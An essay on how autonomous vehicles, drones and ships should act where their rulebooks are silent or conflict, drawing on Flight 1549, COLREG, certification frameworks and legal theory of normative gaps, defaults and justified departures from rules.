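# How autonomous systems should act where the rules do not cover the situation

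## Rules, skilled operators and machines that replace them

An autonomous system is a machine that makes and carries out its own decisions without continuous human control. Driverless cars and some drones are examples. These machines operate in fields where people have long followed rules, such as traffic law, the rules of the air, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, and the procedures that airlines and shipping companies write for their crews. No set of rules covers every situation, so society has relied on the trained judgement of pilots, ships' masters and drivers to handle the rest. Engineers and regulators now have to decide what a machine should do in those situations.

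US Airways Flight 1549 is an example of that judgement. On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and, less than two minutes later, flew into a flock of Canada geese at about 2,750 feet. Both engines lost nearly all thrust. The crew had a checklist for the failure of both engines, but it was meant for high altitude, where pilots have time to work through a long document. According to *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's reconstruction of the flight, no checklist existed for the same failure at low altitude. The restart procedure required diving to reach 300 knots, and the aircraft was too low to do that. The instructions for landing on water were in the third part of the checklist, and the crew got through only nine of the fifteen steps in the first part.

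The captain switched on the auxiliary power unit, which supplies electricity and compressed air when the engines cannot, although the crew never reached the step that called for it. He turned back toward LaGuardia, rejected the runways that the controller offered there and at Teterboro in New Jersey, and chose the Hudson River. The crew ignored a stream of collision and terrain warnings because they were too busy to respond and had no thrust to do so. Shortly before touchdown the captain asked the first officer, who had none, for ideas. The aircraft landed on the river three and a half minutes after it hit the geese, and everyone survived.

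The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, judged that ditching had offered the best chance of survival. It also found that the auxiliary power unit had helped by keeping the flight computers' stall protection running. Its conclusions, which appear in the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025), state that the checklist "did not fully apply" but was the most applicable one the crew had, so the rules covered part of the situation. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* lists the crew's decisions first among the reasons people survived, alongside rescuers who happened to be close and rafts that the aircraft happened to carry but was not required to. It was only after the accident that the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude.

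### Basic terms

The *rulebook* for a task is all the explicit rules that apply to it, including laws, regulations and an operator's own procedures. The US Airways checklist was part of the rulebook for Flight 1549. An *uncovered situation*, or gap, is one where the rulebook gives no answer about what to do. There are several kinds of gap.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines *regulation* more narrowly, as the rules, policies and laws that a recognised authority sets to make the design and operation of systems safe. It defines *certification* as an independent body's finding that a system complies with those regulations. Certification is more a legal act than a scientific one. The certifier usually relies on standards, documents in which expert panels explain how to show compliance.

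Autonomy comes in degrees. A robot that a person steers from a distance has none, however advanced its motors. Fisher and colleagues adapt a scale from the car industry. For situations the rules do not cover, the most important step on that scale is between "conditional" autonomy, where a person may look away but must take over on request, and "high" autonomy, where the person may leave. For ships, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has adopted a safety code called the MASS Code. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, reports that an advanced draft of the code defines an autonomous ship as one whose systems are designed and proven to run without human assistance or interaction. Such a ship may still have people on board.

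Designers also state the conditions in which a system is meant to work, called its *operational design domain*. For automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes among these conditions restrictions of place, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. Situations that the rules do not cover can still arise within the domain. Flight 1549 was a scheduled service in clear weather with ten miles' visibility, and a car can keep to its approved streets and hours and still meet something that nobody foresaw. The Commission allows for this by including unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability in its definition of "critical scenarios".

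### The part of the job that nobody wrote down

Authorities examine pilots, ships' masters and drivers before licensing them, and afterwards largely trust them. As a result, Fisher and colleagues point out, engineers of traditional systems often under-specify the requirements for the human operator. Everyone assumes that a trained person will behave professionally, but this is "never spelled out in any system requirement".

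The omission is easy to miss because what is left out is so obvious. No regulation requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft still has both wings, because a pilot would notice if it didn't. Pilots also know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, can recognise a sound as bad the first time they hear it, and do not want to crash. Fisher and colleagues cite an incident in which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. Nobody had needed to specify that ability in advance, but an engineer who replaces the pilot with software can't assume the software will have it.

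Engineers verify a system by checking its behaviour against a statement of what it should do. If that statement left out the human's share of the work, they have nothing to check against when software takes over that share. Existing practice makes this worse because certifiers often assume, as Fisher and colleagues put it, that the possible hazards form a finite list, that experts can identify all of them beforehand, and that the list will not change while the system is in service. With a skilled person on board, errors in these assumptions were often survivable, since the person could deal with some of the hazards the list had missed. Without that person, the list has to be complete, or the machine needs some other way of coping with what it leaves out.

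Lawmakers face a similar difficulty. In *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2021) noted that the standards that touched on autonomy seemed to assume either that a human would always be there to resolve conflicts quickly or that the system would make no decisions of its own in unanticipated situations. Neither assumption holds for a fully autonomous vehicle.

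Regulators have since acted, mostly by using the skilled human as the standard. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation was still a draft when the United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and each country can object or decline to apply it. The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles similarly define a risk as "unreasonable" if it is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* describes a non-mandatory code, in effect from 1 July 2026, that holds autonomous cargo ships to the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

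This brings back the unwritten standard as a formal requirement without writing it down, and the standard is less definite than it looks. On United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989, a disk in the tail engine burst and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, which left the pilots without working flight controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Struggle to Gain Control of Jet Told* reported at the time that there was no written procedure for this, and that the airline had not trained its crews for it because it thought such a failure extremely unlikely. The crew steered with the throttles of the two remaining engines and got the aircraft to the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, where it crashed. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10* quotes the NTSB as writing that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations". A machine that only met reasonable expectations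 would presumably have done worse, yet it would seem to meet the "competent" standard.

Under the MASS Code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when ashore, according to *New international framework to regulate MASS*, an account by IFSMA, the international federation of shipmasters' associations. A master could therefore be responsible for a decision they neither made nor saw. But the shipping news site gCaptain lists the master's legal role in autonomous operations among the issues that the IMO's review had found unresolved, along with the duties of remote operators and liability for decisions that a machine makes.

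### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues propose sorting a machine's decisions into three layers. The *reactions layer* is fast, low-level control that responds directly to the surroundings. The *rules layer* explicitly describes the behaviour required in normal situations. The *principles layer* holds general aims, often ranked by priority, and applies in exceptional situations for which no regulation prescribes an action. Their example from human flying is airmanship, a pilot's general good judgement.

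| Layer | In an aircraft | In a car | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Autopilot | Lane following, speed control | Moment-to-moment control |
| Rules | Rules of the air | Rules of the road | Situations that someone anticipated |
| Principles | Airmanship | "Avoid harm to humans where possible" | Situations that nobody anticipated |

Some machines don't need all three layers. A robot vacuum cleaner that jams or overheats can switch itself off, and people will step around it, so its principles layer is trivial. A drone over a town needs more than that, because it could fall on someone if it switched itself off.

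Dividing a system into layers lets people check each layer by different methods, even if the layers are not separate pieces of software. Engineers can test an autopilot in simulation. Researchers have used formal verification to prove mathematically that a model of a drone's decision-making software obeys a subset of the rules of the air. For the upper two layers, Fisher and colleagues favour a rational agent, a program organised around explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, because an examiner can then find out why it acted as well as what it did. For example, a car might speed because it has the wrong speed limit in memory or because it has concluded that nothing else will prevent a crash, and these are different faults, if both are faults at all. Methods for checking the principles layer were the least developed. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it and of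 only a few early attempts to verify it formally. One of these used a simple ethical ranking of outcomes for a drone in situations its rules did not cover.

The scheme fits Flight 1549 fairly well. Stall protection belongs with reactions, the checklist with rules, and the decision to land on the river with principles. Starting the auxiliary power unit is harder to place. It was a step in the checklist, but the captain did it out of order, while the first officer was still finding the page, because he knew what the unit could do. He was already using his judgement while the rules still applied. A machine that consulted its principles only after its rules had failed might have been slower to start the unit.

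Fisher and colleagues call a system reliable to the extent that it makes good decisions in all situations, but they leave the question of what counts as a good decision outside their scope, noting that cultures differ about it. That is reasonable for a paper about verification, but it means that their diagram includes a principles layer whose contents are mostly unspecified. One of their sample principles for cars is to slow down if the perceived risk of collision is high. Nobody can check whether a car follows this principle until someone decides what level of risk counts as high, and once someone has, it is hard to see how the principle differs from another rule with gaps of its own.

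The principles layer also has two jobs that may not belong together. It must choose an action where no rule exists and decide when to break a rule that does. The paper's example of rule-breaking is a failing drone that can either stay out of a forbidden but unpopulated zone and crash among people, or tell air traffic control and enter the zone. The drone has a clear rule, but following it would be terrible. A machine could be good at handling such conflicts and very bad at choosing what to do where no rule applied. The paper doesn't explain how a machine would recognise either situation. It lists this among the questions that whoever writes the requirements must answer, and suggests looking for requirements in the way authorities license people.

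### Sensible, rational, safe and ethical

Someone who wants a machine to "do the right thing" where the rules do not cover the situation may mean any of four things. A *rational* action is the one that best serves the machine's goals given the information it has, even if those goals are bad. A *safe* action keeps risk within an acceptable level, which the European Commission sets by comparison with manual driving. An *ethical* action gives proper weight to the interests of everyone it affects. A *sensible* action is one that a competent member of the trade would recognise as a reasonable way to do the job in the circumstances.

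Rational, safe, sensible and ethical decisions often coincide, but a single decision can be some of these and not others. Fisher and colleagues imagine an automated air traffic control system that must keep the airspace free of conflicts, and observe that it could do so by grounding every aircraft. Suppose it does this when it meets radio interference in one corner of its airspace that no procedure mentions. The decision is rational given the system's goal, and safe as far as collisions go. No human controller would call it sensible, because the point of the job is to get aircraft to where they are going. If one of the grounded aircraft was due to carry a patient to hospital, the decision is arguably unethical as well. Releasing that flight would resolve the ethical objection but leave the rest of the day's traffic grounded for no good reason. Replacing the goal with prompt take-offs would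 not help either, because the rational course would then be to launch every aircraft at once, which is not safe.

Fisher and colleagues propose to fix this by including a minimum level of traffic in the requirements. For instance, the system must grant take-off requests within a reasonable time, with stated exceptions. That works for this case because somebody anticipated it.

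## What it means for rules not to cover a case

Anyone can check exactly which cases a small enough rulebook covers. Two Argentine legal philosophers, Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, worked out the method for legal codes in *Normative Systems* (1971), but it works for other rules too. The first step is to list the properties of a situation that the rules treat as relevant. The second is to form every combination of those properties, each of which describes one kind of case. The third is to look up what the rules require or permit in each case. Alchourrón and Bulygin call a case with no solution a *normative gap*.

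Suppose a driverless car has a rulebook of three rules, which together mention three properties: whether its lane is blocked, whether the centre line is solid or broken, and whether a person is directing traffic.

1. If someone is directing traffic, obey them.
2. If no one is directing traffic and the lane is clear, keep in the lane.
3. If no one is directing traffic, the lane is blocked and the centre line is broken, pass the obstruction when the way is clear.

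Three properties with two values each give eight cases.

| Someone directing traffic? | Lane | Centre line | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Clear | Broken | Obey them (Rule 1) |
| Yes | Clear | Solid | Obey them (Rule 1) |
| Yes | Blocked | Broken | Obey them (Rule 1) |
| Yes | Blocked | Solid | Obey them (Rule 1) |
| No | Clear | Broken | Keep in lane (Rule 2) |
| No | Clear | Solid | Keep in lane (Rule 2) |
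| No | Blocked | Broken | Pass when clear (Rule 3) |
| No | Blocked | Solid | None |

Rules can fail to cover an ordinary situation, such as a car stuck behind a parked delivery van, next to a solid line, with nobody there to wave it through.

*Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa* (Rodríguez, 1999) retells Alchourrón and Bulygin's example of a gap in the Argentine Civil Code. The code dealt with land that someone had transferred to a third party without owning it. Whether the true owner could get the land back depended on whether the transferor had acted in good faith, whether the recipient had, and whether the recipient had paid. The code had solutions for various combinations of these conditions, but none for the case where the transferor and recipient had both acted in good faith and the recipient had paid.

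Rodríguez notes that, strictly, a gap is a case without a full solution. For a single action, a full solution settles both whether the agent may do it and whether it may refrain, so the action is obligatory, forbidden or optional. If the drafters of the toy rulebook meant Rule 3 as an instruction to pass, the case is covered. If they meant only that the car *may* pass, no rule settles whether it may also stay behind the van, and the table has a second gap.

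Each further yes-or-no property doubles the number of cases, so ten properties would give 1,024. A computer can check that many easily, and a broad rule covers many of them at once (Rule 1 covers half the cases no matter how many properties there are). The hard part is the list of properties. Navarro points out in *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* that the method treats them as logically independent. Real properties often aren't, so someone has to strike out the impossible combinations. More importantly, a rulebook is complete only relative to a list. If the designers add "an ambulance is approaching from behind", each of the eight cases splits into two, and the three rules treat both halves alike. By this test the rulebook is no less complete than before, although nobody considered ambulances when writing the rules.

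### Silence and its neighbours

Legal theorists spent much of the twentieth century arguing about whether gaps in the law exist, and some of them meant different things by "gap". Chiassoni (2021), in *Legal Gaps*, reports three positions. Hermann Kantorowicz held that every legal order must contain gaps, Hans Kelsen that none can, and Alchourrón and Bulygin that some do and some don't. But Kantorowicz meant cases where a rule's meaning is indeterminate, so he was not contradicting people who denied that a rule could be missing altogether. An engineer who asks whether a rulebook "covers" a situation can fall into the same confusion, because a machine can fail to get a usable answer for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

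The toy rulebook's solid-line case is one of *silence*, in which the facts are known and the words are clear, but no rule applies. If snow has covered the centre line, the rulebook may have an answer, but the car can't determine which row of the table it is in. Alchourrón and Bulygin call this a gap of knowledge. Courts deal with it by presumption, so if the claimant fails to prove the facts, the defendant wins.

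The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which date from 1972 and are known as COLREG, contain a presumption of this kind. Under Rule 7 of the current edition, *COLREG* (2026), if there is any doubt about whether a risk of collision exists, "such risk shall be deemed to exist". That is a sensible instruction to a person, but a programmer would have to decide how much doubt counts as "any". A sensor's estimate is never quite certain, so a ship programmed to apply the words literally would treat every distant echo as a threat.

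Missing facts are easy to mistake for a different problem, in which a rule's wording doesn't settle whether it applies. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in 1958. A rule forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car counts as one. Someone can know everything about the roller skates and still not know whether the rule applies to them. Hart later called this feature of rules *open texture*, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

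Waismann used the term "open texture" in 1945 for something slightly more fundamental than vagueness. A vague word already has borderline cases, and people can sharpen it by agreeing on a definition. Waismann argued that even a word nobody finds vague can become undecided when something new turns up. He imagined a creature that looked like a cat and then grew to a gigantic size.

Rule 3 of COLREG counts two ships as being in sight of each other only if one can be "observed visually" from the other. This was clear enough when every ship had a person on the bridge, but it is less clear whether a ship without a crew has visually observed a tanker that it picks up through fog with an infrared camera. The answer changes what the ship must do. When two power-driven vessels in sight of each other are crossing, one must give way and the other must hold its course. Porathe, a Norwegian researcher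 in maritime navigation, explains in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* that in fog, when the vessels are not in sight of each other, both are responsible for avoiding a collision. Porathe also notes that "restricted visibility" refers to the human eye. COLREG's definition of the term doesn't remove the difficulty, because it lists fog, mist, falling snow, heavy rain and sandstorms, and then adds "any other similar causes".

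The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that Hart had made the clear cases look too easy. In a 1958 reply, he imagined local patriots who want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, yet it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles in the park was meant for it. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell the clear cases from the doubtful ones without asking what the rule is for.

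This disagreement affects how to build software that looks for gaps in rules. If Hart is right, the software can check the words first and do a more elaborate analysis only when they leave the matter open. If Fuller is right, that software would classify the memorial truck as a clear case without checking whether the rule's purpose applies to it. I think a defender of Hart might reply that the truck does fall under the rule, and the problem is that the rule gives a poor answer.

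That description is more useful for sorting cases because it distinguishes a rule that gives no answer from one that gives a bad answer. However, it does not help the software detect a problem.

Rule 1 of the toy rulebook can fail in the same way. If a teenager in a fluorescent jacket waves cars into a ditch for fun, the rule requires the car to obey because a person is directing traffic. The drafters never considered whether the person has any authority. Alchourrón and Bulygin call this an *axiological gap*, a case where a property that should affect the answer doesn't. The name is unfortunate, since the rulebook does have an answer, and by their definitions no case can be both a normative gap and an axiological gap.

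Rules can also leave a real gap when a situation involves something the drafters never considered. In *Legal Indeterminacy*, Navarro and Rodríguez (2014) explain that every analysis of this kind starts from a *universe of discourse*, the set of situations that share some defining property. The three rules in the toy rulebook presuppose a road with lanes, so they cannot be applied on a flooded street where nobody can make out a lane.

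Alchourrón and Bulygin thought that courts should handle missing facts with presumptions and undecided words by redefining them. But they also treated vagueness as a kind of ignorance, as if every word had an exact boundary that people happen not to know. Navarro objects that, if so, there is no good reason to separate the two problems. There is still a practical reason, which is that they call for different responses. Suppose the car's software reports a 60 per cent chance that a figure at the roadside is directing traffic. The light may be bad, in which case the car can slow down and look again. Or the figure may be a passer-by waving a torch, and the people who labelled the training images disagreed about whether that counts as directing traffic. Looking again won't settle that disagreement, but the software reports the same 60 per cent in both cases.

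Poggi (2022), in *Lacune e interpretazione giuridica in Normative systems*, raises the broader objection that finding a gap depends largely on how the rules are interpreted. Rule 3 of the toy rulebook, for example, allows passing if the line is broken. A lawyer could read that as "only if the line is broken", in which case the car must wait when the line is solid. Another lawyer could argue that the lane is blocked either way, so the car should pass with extra care. According to Chiassoni, the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio thought the mark of a true gap was that there are usually two ways to fill it, which lead to opposite results. The table of eight cases is therefore exact only once someone has decided how to read the rules.

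### Three ships

COLREG's main rules for encounters cover two ships at a time. Rule 15 begins "When two power-driven vessels are crossing", and requires the vessel that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side to keep out of the way. Rule 16 requires that vessel to take "early and substantial action", and Rule 17 requires the other to keep its course and speed. The overtaking and head-on rules also describe encounters between two vessels.

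Suppose a container ship is on a collision course with both a tanker crossing from starboard and a ferry crossing from port. The container ship has the tanker on its starboard side, so it must keep out of the tanker's way. The ferry has the container ship on *its* starboard side, so the ferry must give way and the container ship must keep its course and speed, which it cannot do while keeping out of the tanker's way.

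This case is better treated as a conflict between rules than as silence, with the encounter rules applied to each pair of ships. If "two vessels" meant exactly two, no encounter rule would apply to three, and the container ship would have only general duties, such as keeping a look-out and proceeding at a safe speed. That seems wrong, because the tanker's crew expect the container ship to give way, the ferry's crew expect it to hold its course, and the presence of a third ship makes neither expectation unreasonable. COLREG is still silent on which of the two duties takes priority. Verma, Varghese and colleagues make the general point in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation* that the regulations focus on a single pair of ships and give no explicit order when three or more duties overlap. Their example is a tanker in a narrow channel that must hold its course under one rule,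 give way under another and keep clear as an overtaking vessel under a third.

Rule 2(b) of COLREG requires mariners to take account of special circumstances that may make a departure from the rules necessary "to avoid immediate danger". But the duty to give way calls for early action, when the ships may still be miles apart and nobody is in immediate danger. Read literally, the clause would let the container ship depart from the rules only once its dilemma had become an emergency.

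Verma and colleagues propose to supply the missing order. They start from a hierarchy that mariners and courts already recognise in practice, although no text lays it down:

- emergencies
- vessels with a special status, such as those that cannot manoeuvre
- restricted visibility
- narrow channels and traffic lanes
- the ordinary encounter rules

One approach to conflicting rules is to apply the maxims that judges use, chiefly that a specific rule overrides a general one, and to cite the court decisions behind each step. For instance, in the 2021 *Ever Smart* case, the UK Supreme Court considered a conflict between the crossing rules and the narrow-channel rule at the entrance to a channel. A machine that ranks rules this way can also log which rule it put first and why.

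The ranking works best when the clashing duties come from different levels. In the case of the container ship, both duties come from the ordinary encounter rules, applied once to the tanker and once to the ferry, and neither is more specific than the other. The decision therefore falls to a later step in the scheme, in which the controller checks the remaining risk of collision and adjusts course or speed. This step may well produce a safe manoeuvre, but it uses an estimate of danger rather than the rules to choose one.

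Porathe describes an afternoon in November 2018 off Skagen, at the northern tip of Denmark, when traffic was so dense that giving way to one ship could create a conflict with another, setting off an unpredictable chain of further conflicts. COLREG also doesn't define "early" in miles or minutes, and acting as early as a ship would in the open ocean may be impossible in a crowded strait.

### Hart's argument that rules must run out

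Could better drafting fix all this? Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that it could not. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People write rules in advance and in general terms.
2. To provide for every case in advance, they would need to know every feature that a case could have, and every way in which those features could combine.
3. They do not know this. Hart called it our relative ignorance of fact.
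4. Where people have not imagined a case, they have not decided what they want in it. Hart called this our relative indeterminacy of aim.
5. So there will be cases that the rules have not settled, or have settled without anyone having thought about them.

The handicap described in premise 4 is the more interesting of the two. The people who banned vehicles from the park wanted it to be quiet. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, someone has to choose between a little of that quiet and the child's fun. The drafters never faced that choice, so we can't say they made it badly.

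The argument does not prove that every rulebook has gaps, because it fails at premise 2. A drafter can cover infinitely many cases without knowing anything about them by adding one line, such as "in all other cases, stop". The argument does show that complete coverage means deciding some cases without knowing what they involve. Hart seems to have accepted this. Navarro reads him as claiming both that language leaves some cases open and that there are good reasons not to want tools that would fix the whole future in advance. Porathe reaches a similar view about COLREG. Rewriting the rules in miles, degrees and minutes would make them very long without covering everything, so he would keep the rules general and put the precise numbers in the software.

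Better sensors reduce only one of the two handicaps, the ignorance of fact. A car behind a van can detect conditions on the street at that moment that the rules' drafters could not have known about. The indeterminacy of aim remains until someone decides how much risk to oncoming traffic is worth taking to avoid blocking the road for an hour.

### Closing gaps by default

Some theorists argue that the law has no gaps, because it permits whatever it does not forbid. On this account, a judge who announces a gap usually dislikes the answer the law gives. Kelsen took this view. *The Uncertain Limits of Law* (Navarro, 2018) quotes him as arguing that the legal order permits a person's behaviour whenever it does not oblige the person to behave otherwise.

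The Israeli philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most careful version. He accepted that the law is indeterminate where its terms are vague or its reasons conflict, and denied only that silence could have the same effect. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, reconstructs the argument, which in ordinary language comes to this:

1. The law gives a complete answer about an action if it either requires the action or permits people to omit it.
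2. The law permits people to omit an action whenever it does not require the action. This is a definition.
3. A gap would therefore be a case where the law does not require the action and does not permit people to omit it either.
4. By step 2, that is a case where the law both does not require the action and does require it, which is a contradiction.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends entirely on step 2. If "permitted" means "not forbidden", then the principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted means only that whatever is not forbidden is not forbidden. Bulygin (2002), in *El silencio del derecho*, compares it to the statement that it isn't true that it is raining if and only if it isn't raining, which gives no information about the weather.

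The critics therefore distinguish two kinds of permission. Ratti and Rodríguez (2015), in *On Coherence as a Formal Property of Normative Systems*, define them for an action *p* and a set of norms *S*:

- *p* is *negatively* permitted if *S* contains no norm that forbids *p*.
- *p* is *positively* permitted if *S* contains a norm that permits *p*.

If a system of rules *S* is both consistent and complete, a rule in *S* permits an act exactly when no rule in *S* forbids it. Anyone who infers "a rule permits it" from "no rule forbids it" has therefore assumed the completeness that the argument was supposed to prove.

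An engineer could use Bulygin's test to tell whether a rulebook permits an action or just has no rule about it. The test is to add a ban on the action and check for a contradiction. The toy rulebook has no rule about crossing a solid line to pass an obstruction, so adding a ban on doing so creates no contradiction. If the rulebook already had a rule that cars may cross the line for that purpose, the ban would contradict it. The two rulebooks therefore differ, even though crossing the line was "not forbidden" in both before the ban was added.

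A defender of Raz can reply that legal statements are claims about what to do, and that "I don't have to" and "I may leave it" are the same thing for someone deciding what to do. This reply has some merit when the person has their own reasons to go on, but it doesn't show that the law has supplied any reasons.

A lawmaker can still enact the principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Article 19 of Argentina's constitution does so, according to Navarro's 2024 paper, and criminal law commonly has a similar rule that there is no crime without a prior law. Lawmakers can also enact the reverse, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden. In *The Gaps in Legal Systems*, Verenich (2017) associates the permissive rule with common-law countries and the reverse with continental European ones, though Argentina's choice suggests that the pattern has exceptions. Either rule would close the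 gap in the toy rulebook.

Under default permission, the car may cross the solid line, wait, reverse, or make a U-turn, because no rule mentions any of these. Default permission gives it no reason to prefer one option over another, so the choice depends on whatever goal its designers gave it, perhaps the shortest journey time. A human driver with the same freedom would use some common sense. Default permission also fails to coordinate cars. If two cars meet from opposite directions beside the van, and no rule gives either one priority, both are allowed to go.

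Under default prohibition, which forbids everything not expressly permitted, the car may not cross the line. But no rule permits it to wait, reverse or turn round in this case either, so everything it could do is forbidden, including staying where it is. To make the rule workable, designers have to name at least one action that is always allowed. Many settings have an obvious candidate, such as stopping, which a car can often do, or refusing to open a file that is not on a list, which usually does little harm in a program that handles office documents. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and default prohibition would have been useless to the crew of Flight 1549.

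Default rules also do not solve the neighbouring problems. The container ship has two explicit duties, so a default rule for cases the rules do not cover does not apply to it. With the roller skates, one must know whether the park rule forbids them before applying a rule about what is not forbidden.

Some cases that the rules leave out also don't need a rule. Kelsen's class of things the law merely fails to forbid includes matters that lawmakers deliberately left to people's own choice and, as Navarro observes in his 2018 paper, acts such as moving one's little finger. Driving rules likewise don't specify which of two empty lanes to take, and a machine that raised an alarm at every such omission could never complete a trip.

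### Closing gaps with a standard

A lawmaker can provide a way of finding an answer instead of a default answer. The British jurist Tony Honoré, whom Navarro discusses, thought that legal systems are complete only in the weaker sense that they have the resources to resolve every problem, and those resources include judges who may "just have to decide".

The best-known clause of this type is Article 1 of the Swiss Civil Code of 1907. If a provision of the code covers the question, by its wording or interpretation, the court must apply it. If none does, the court must follow customary law. If there is no custom either, the court must decide by the rule it would make as legislator, guided by established doctrine and precedent.

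A legislator makes rules for everyone, so that last step requires the judge to find an answer that would be acceptable in every similar case, which is more demanding than doing what seems best. In one way this suits machines better than judges. If a manufacturer installs the same software in fifty thousand cars, they will all do the same thing behind the van, so the manufacturer has made a rule whether it meant to or not. In other ways it suits machines poorly. A Swiss court decides after the event, hears both sides, gives reasons and faces an appeal, while a car has a few seconds to act. The code also gives the power to a court, which has the authority to make law for the parties, and no one has given a car comparable authority.

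The law of war has a different kind of clause. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The Russian delegate, Friedrich Martens, proposed a declaration that became part of the preamble to the convention on land warfare. Under it, civilians and combatants in cases the convention does not include remain protected by principles of international law derived from established usage, the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, includes an updated version.

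Lawyers still dispute the legal force of the Martens clause. On the narrowest reading, it is a reminder that customary law still applies where no treaty does. On a middle reading, courts should also prefer the more humane interpretation of an unclear rule. On the broadest, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law, so a weapon or tactic could be unlawful because it violates them, even if no treaty or custom prohibits it.

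The dispute came up in 1996, when the International Court of Justice considered the legality of nuclear weapons. Russia argued that later treaties had made the clause redundant, and the United Kingdom argued that it did not prohibit anything by itself. The Court affirmed that the clause still applied but did not settle how much legal effect it had on its own. In 2000 a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal took roughly the middle position in *Kupreškić*. That position seems the safest to rely on, because states have rarely accepted that public conscience alone could bind them, and it is unclear who would be entitled to say what public conscience requires.

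Even the narrow reading rules out inferring "this is lawful" from "no treaty forbids this", an inference that default permission makes automatic. A designer could adopt that much without resolving the rest of the dispute. In the case of the van and the solid line, a clause on the Swiss model would require the car to look for a rule that every car could acceptably follow there. A clause on the Martens model would establish only that the car still owes some care to the oncoming cyclist.

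## When a rule covers the case but gives the wrong answer

A *justified departure* is a deliberate breach of a rule that applies to the case, for a reason good enough to defend the breach. Filling a gap also calls for judgement, but it needs no such defence because no rule forbids the action.

The same manoeuvre can fill a gap in the rules or depart from them, depending on the rulebook. No rule in the toy rulebook mentions crossing a solid line to pass a parked van, so a car that crosses is filling a gap. If the designers add "never cross a solid line", the car is departing from a rule. In Britain, the car can comply with the rules while crossing the line to pass the van. Rule 129 of the Highway Code, which *Lines and lane markings on the road* reproduces, bans crossing a solid line but lets drivers do so to enter premises or a side road when it is safe. If the road is clear, they may also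 cross where necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. Crossing to overtake a farm tractor moving at 8 mph would break the rule, because none of the exceptions covers it.

Everyone can read a written exception beforehand, but it exists only if a drafter foresaw the need for it. The law gives people broader permissions for emergencies.

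### Permissions that people already have

Ships have Rule 2(b) of COLREG, whose wording has barely changed since 1864, according to Austin's *General Prudential Rule*. American pilots have 14 CFR 91.3(b), listed in the eCFR under *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. American drivers can plead necessity. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Ford and Stanford University, sets out Florida's version of that defence.

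| Permission | Who may use it | When | How far | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLREG Rule 2(b) | Any vessel | When departure is necessary to avoid immediate danger | No further than the danger requires | The vessel, its owner, master and crew |
| 14 CFR 91.3(b) | The pilot in command | In an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action | Any rule in the same part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires | The pilot, who must report in writing if the regulator asks |
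| Necessity (Florida) | Anyone accused of an offence | When they reasonably believe that significant harm is imminent, did not intentionally cause the danger, and have no other reasonable way to avoid it | The harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused | The accused, before a judge or jury |
| Highway Code Rule 129 | Any driver | In the listed cases | Across the line, if the stated conditions hold | The driver, as with any lawful manoeuvre |

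Courts have kept ships' permission to depart from the rules narrow. In January 2002 an oil tanker, the *Allegiance*, collided with one of its escort tugs in Puget Sound, near Seattle, while overtaking it as the captains had agreed. The trial court treated the agreed manoeuvre as a "special circumstance" under Rule 2(b), so it set aside the rule that an overtaking ship must keep clear and assigned the tanker's operator only a quarter of the blame. McKeown (2006) rejected this reading on appeal in *Crowley Marine Services v. Maritrans Inc*, because the captains' plan had not made it necessary to depart from the rule to avoid immediate danger. McKeown cites a legal treatise's remark that judges could have read many exceptions into the rule if they had wanted to.

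The UK Supreme Court took a similar position in the *Ever Smart* case, *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*. Briggs and Hamblen (2021) describe a "stern test of necessity" and endorse requiring clear proof that following the rules would have caused the danger. They explain that mariners of every nationality, including amateurs, must be able to understand and apply the rules.

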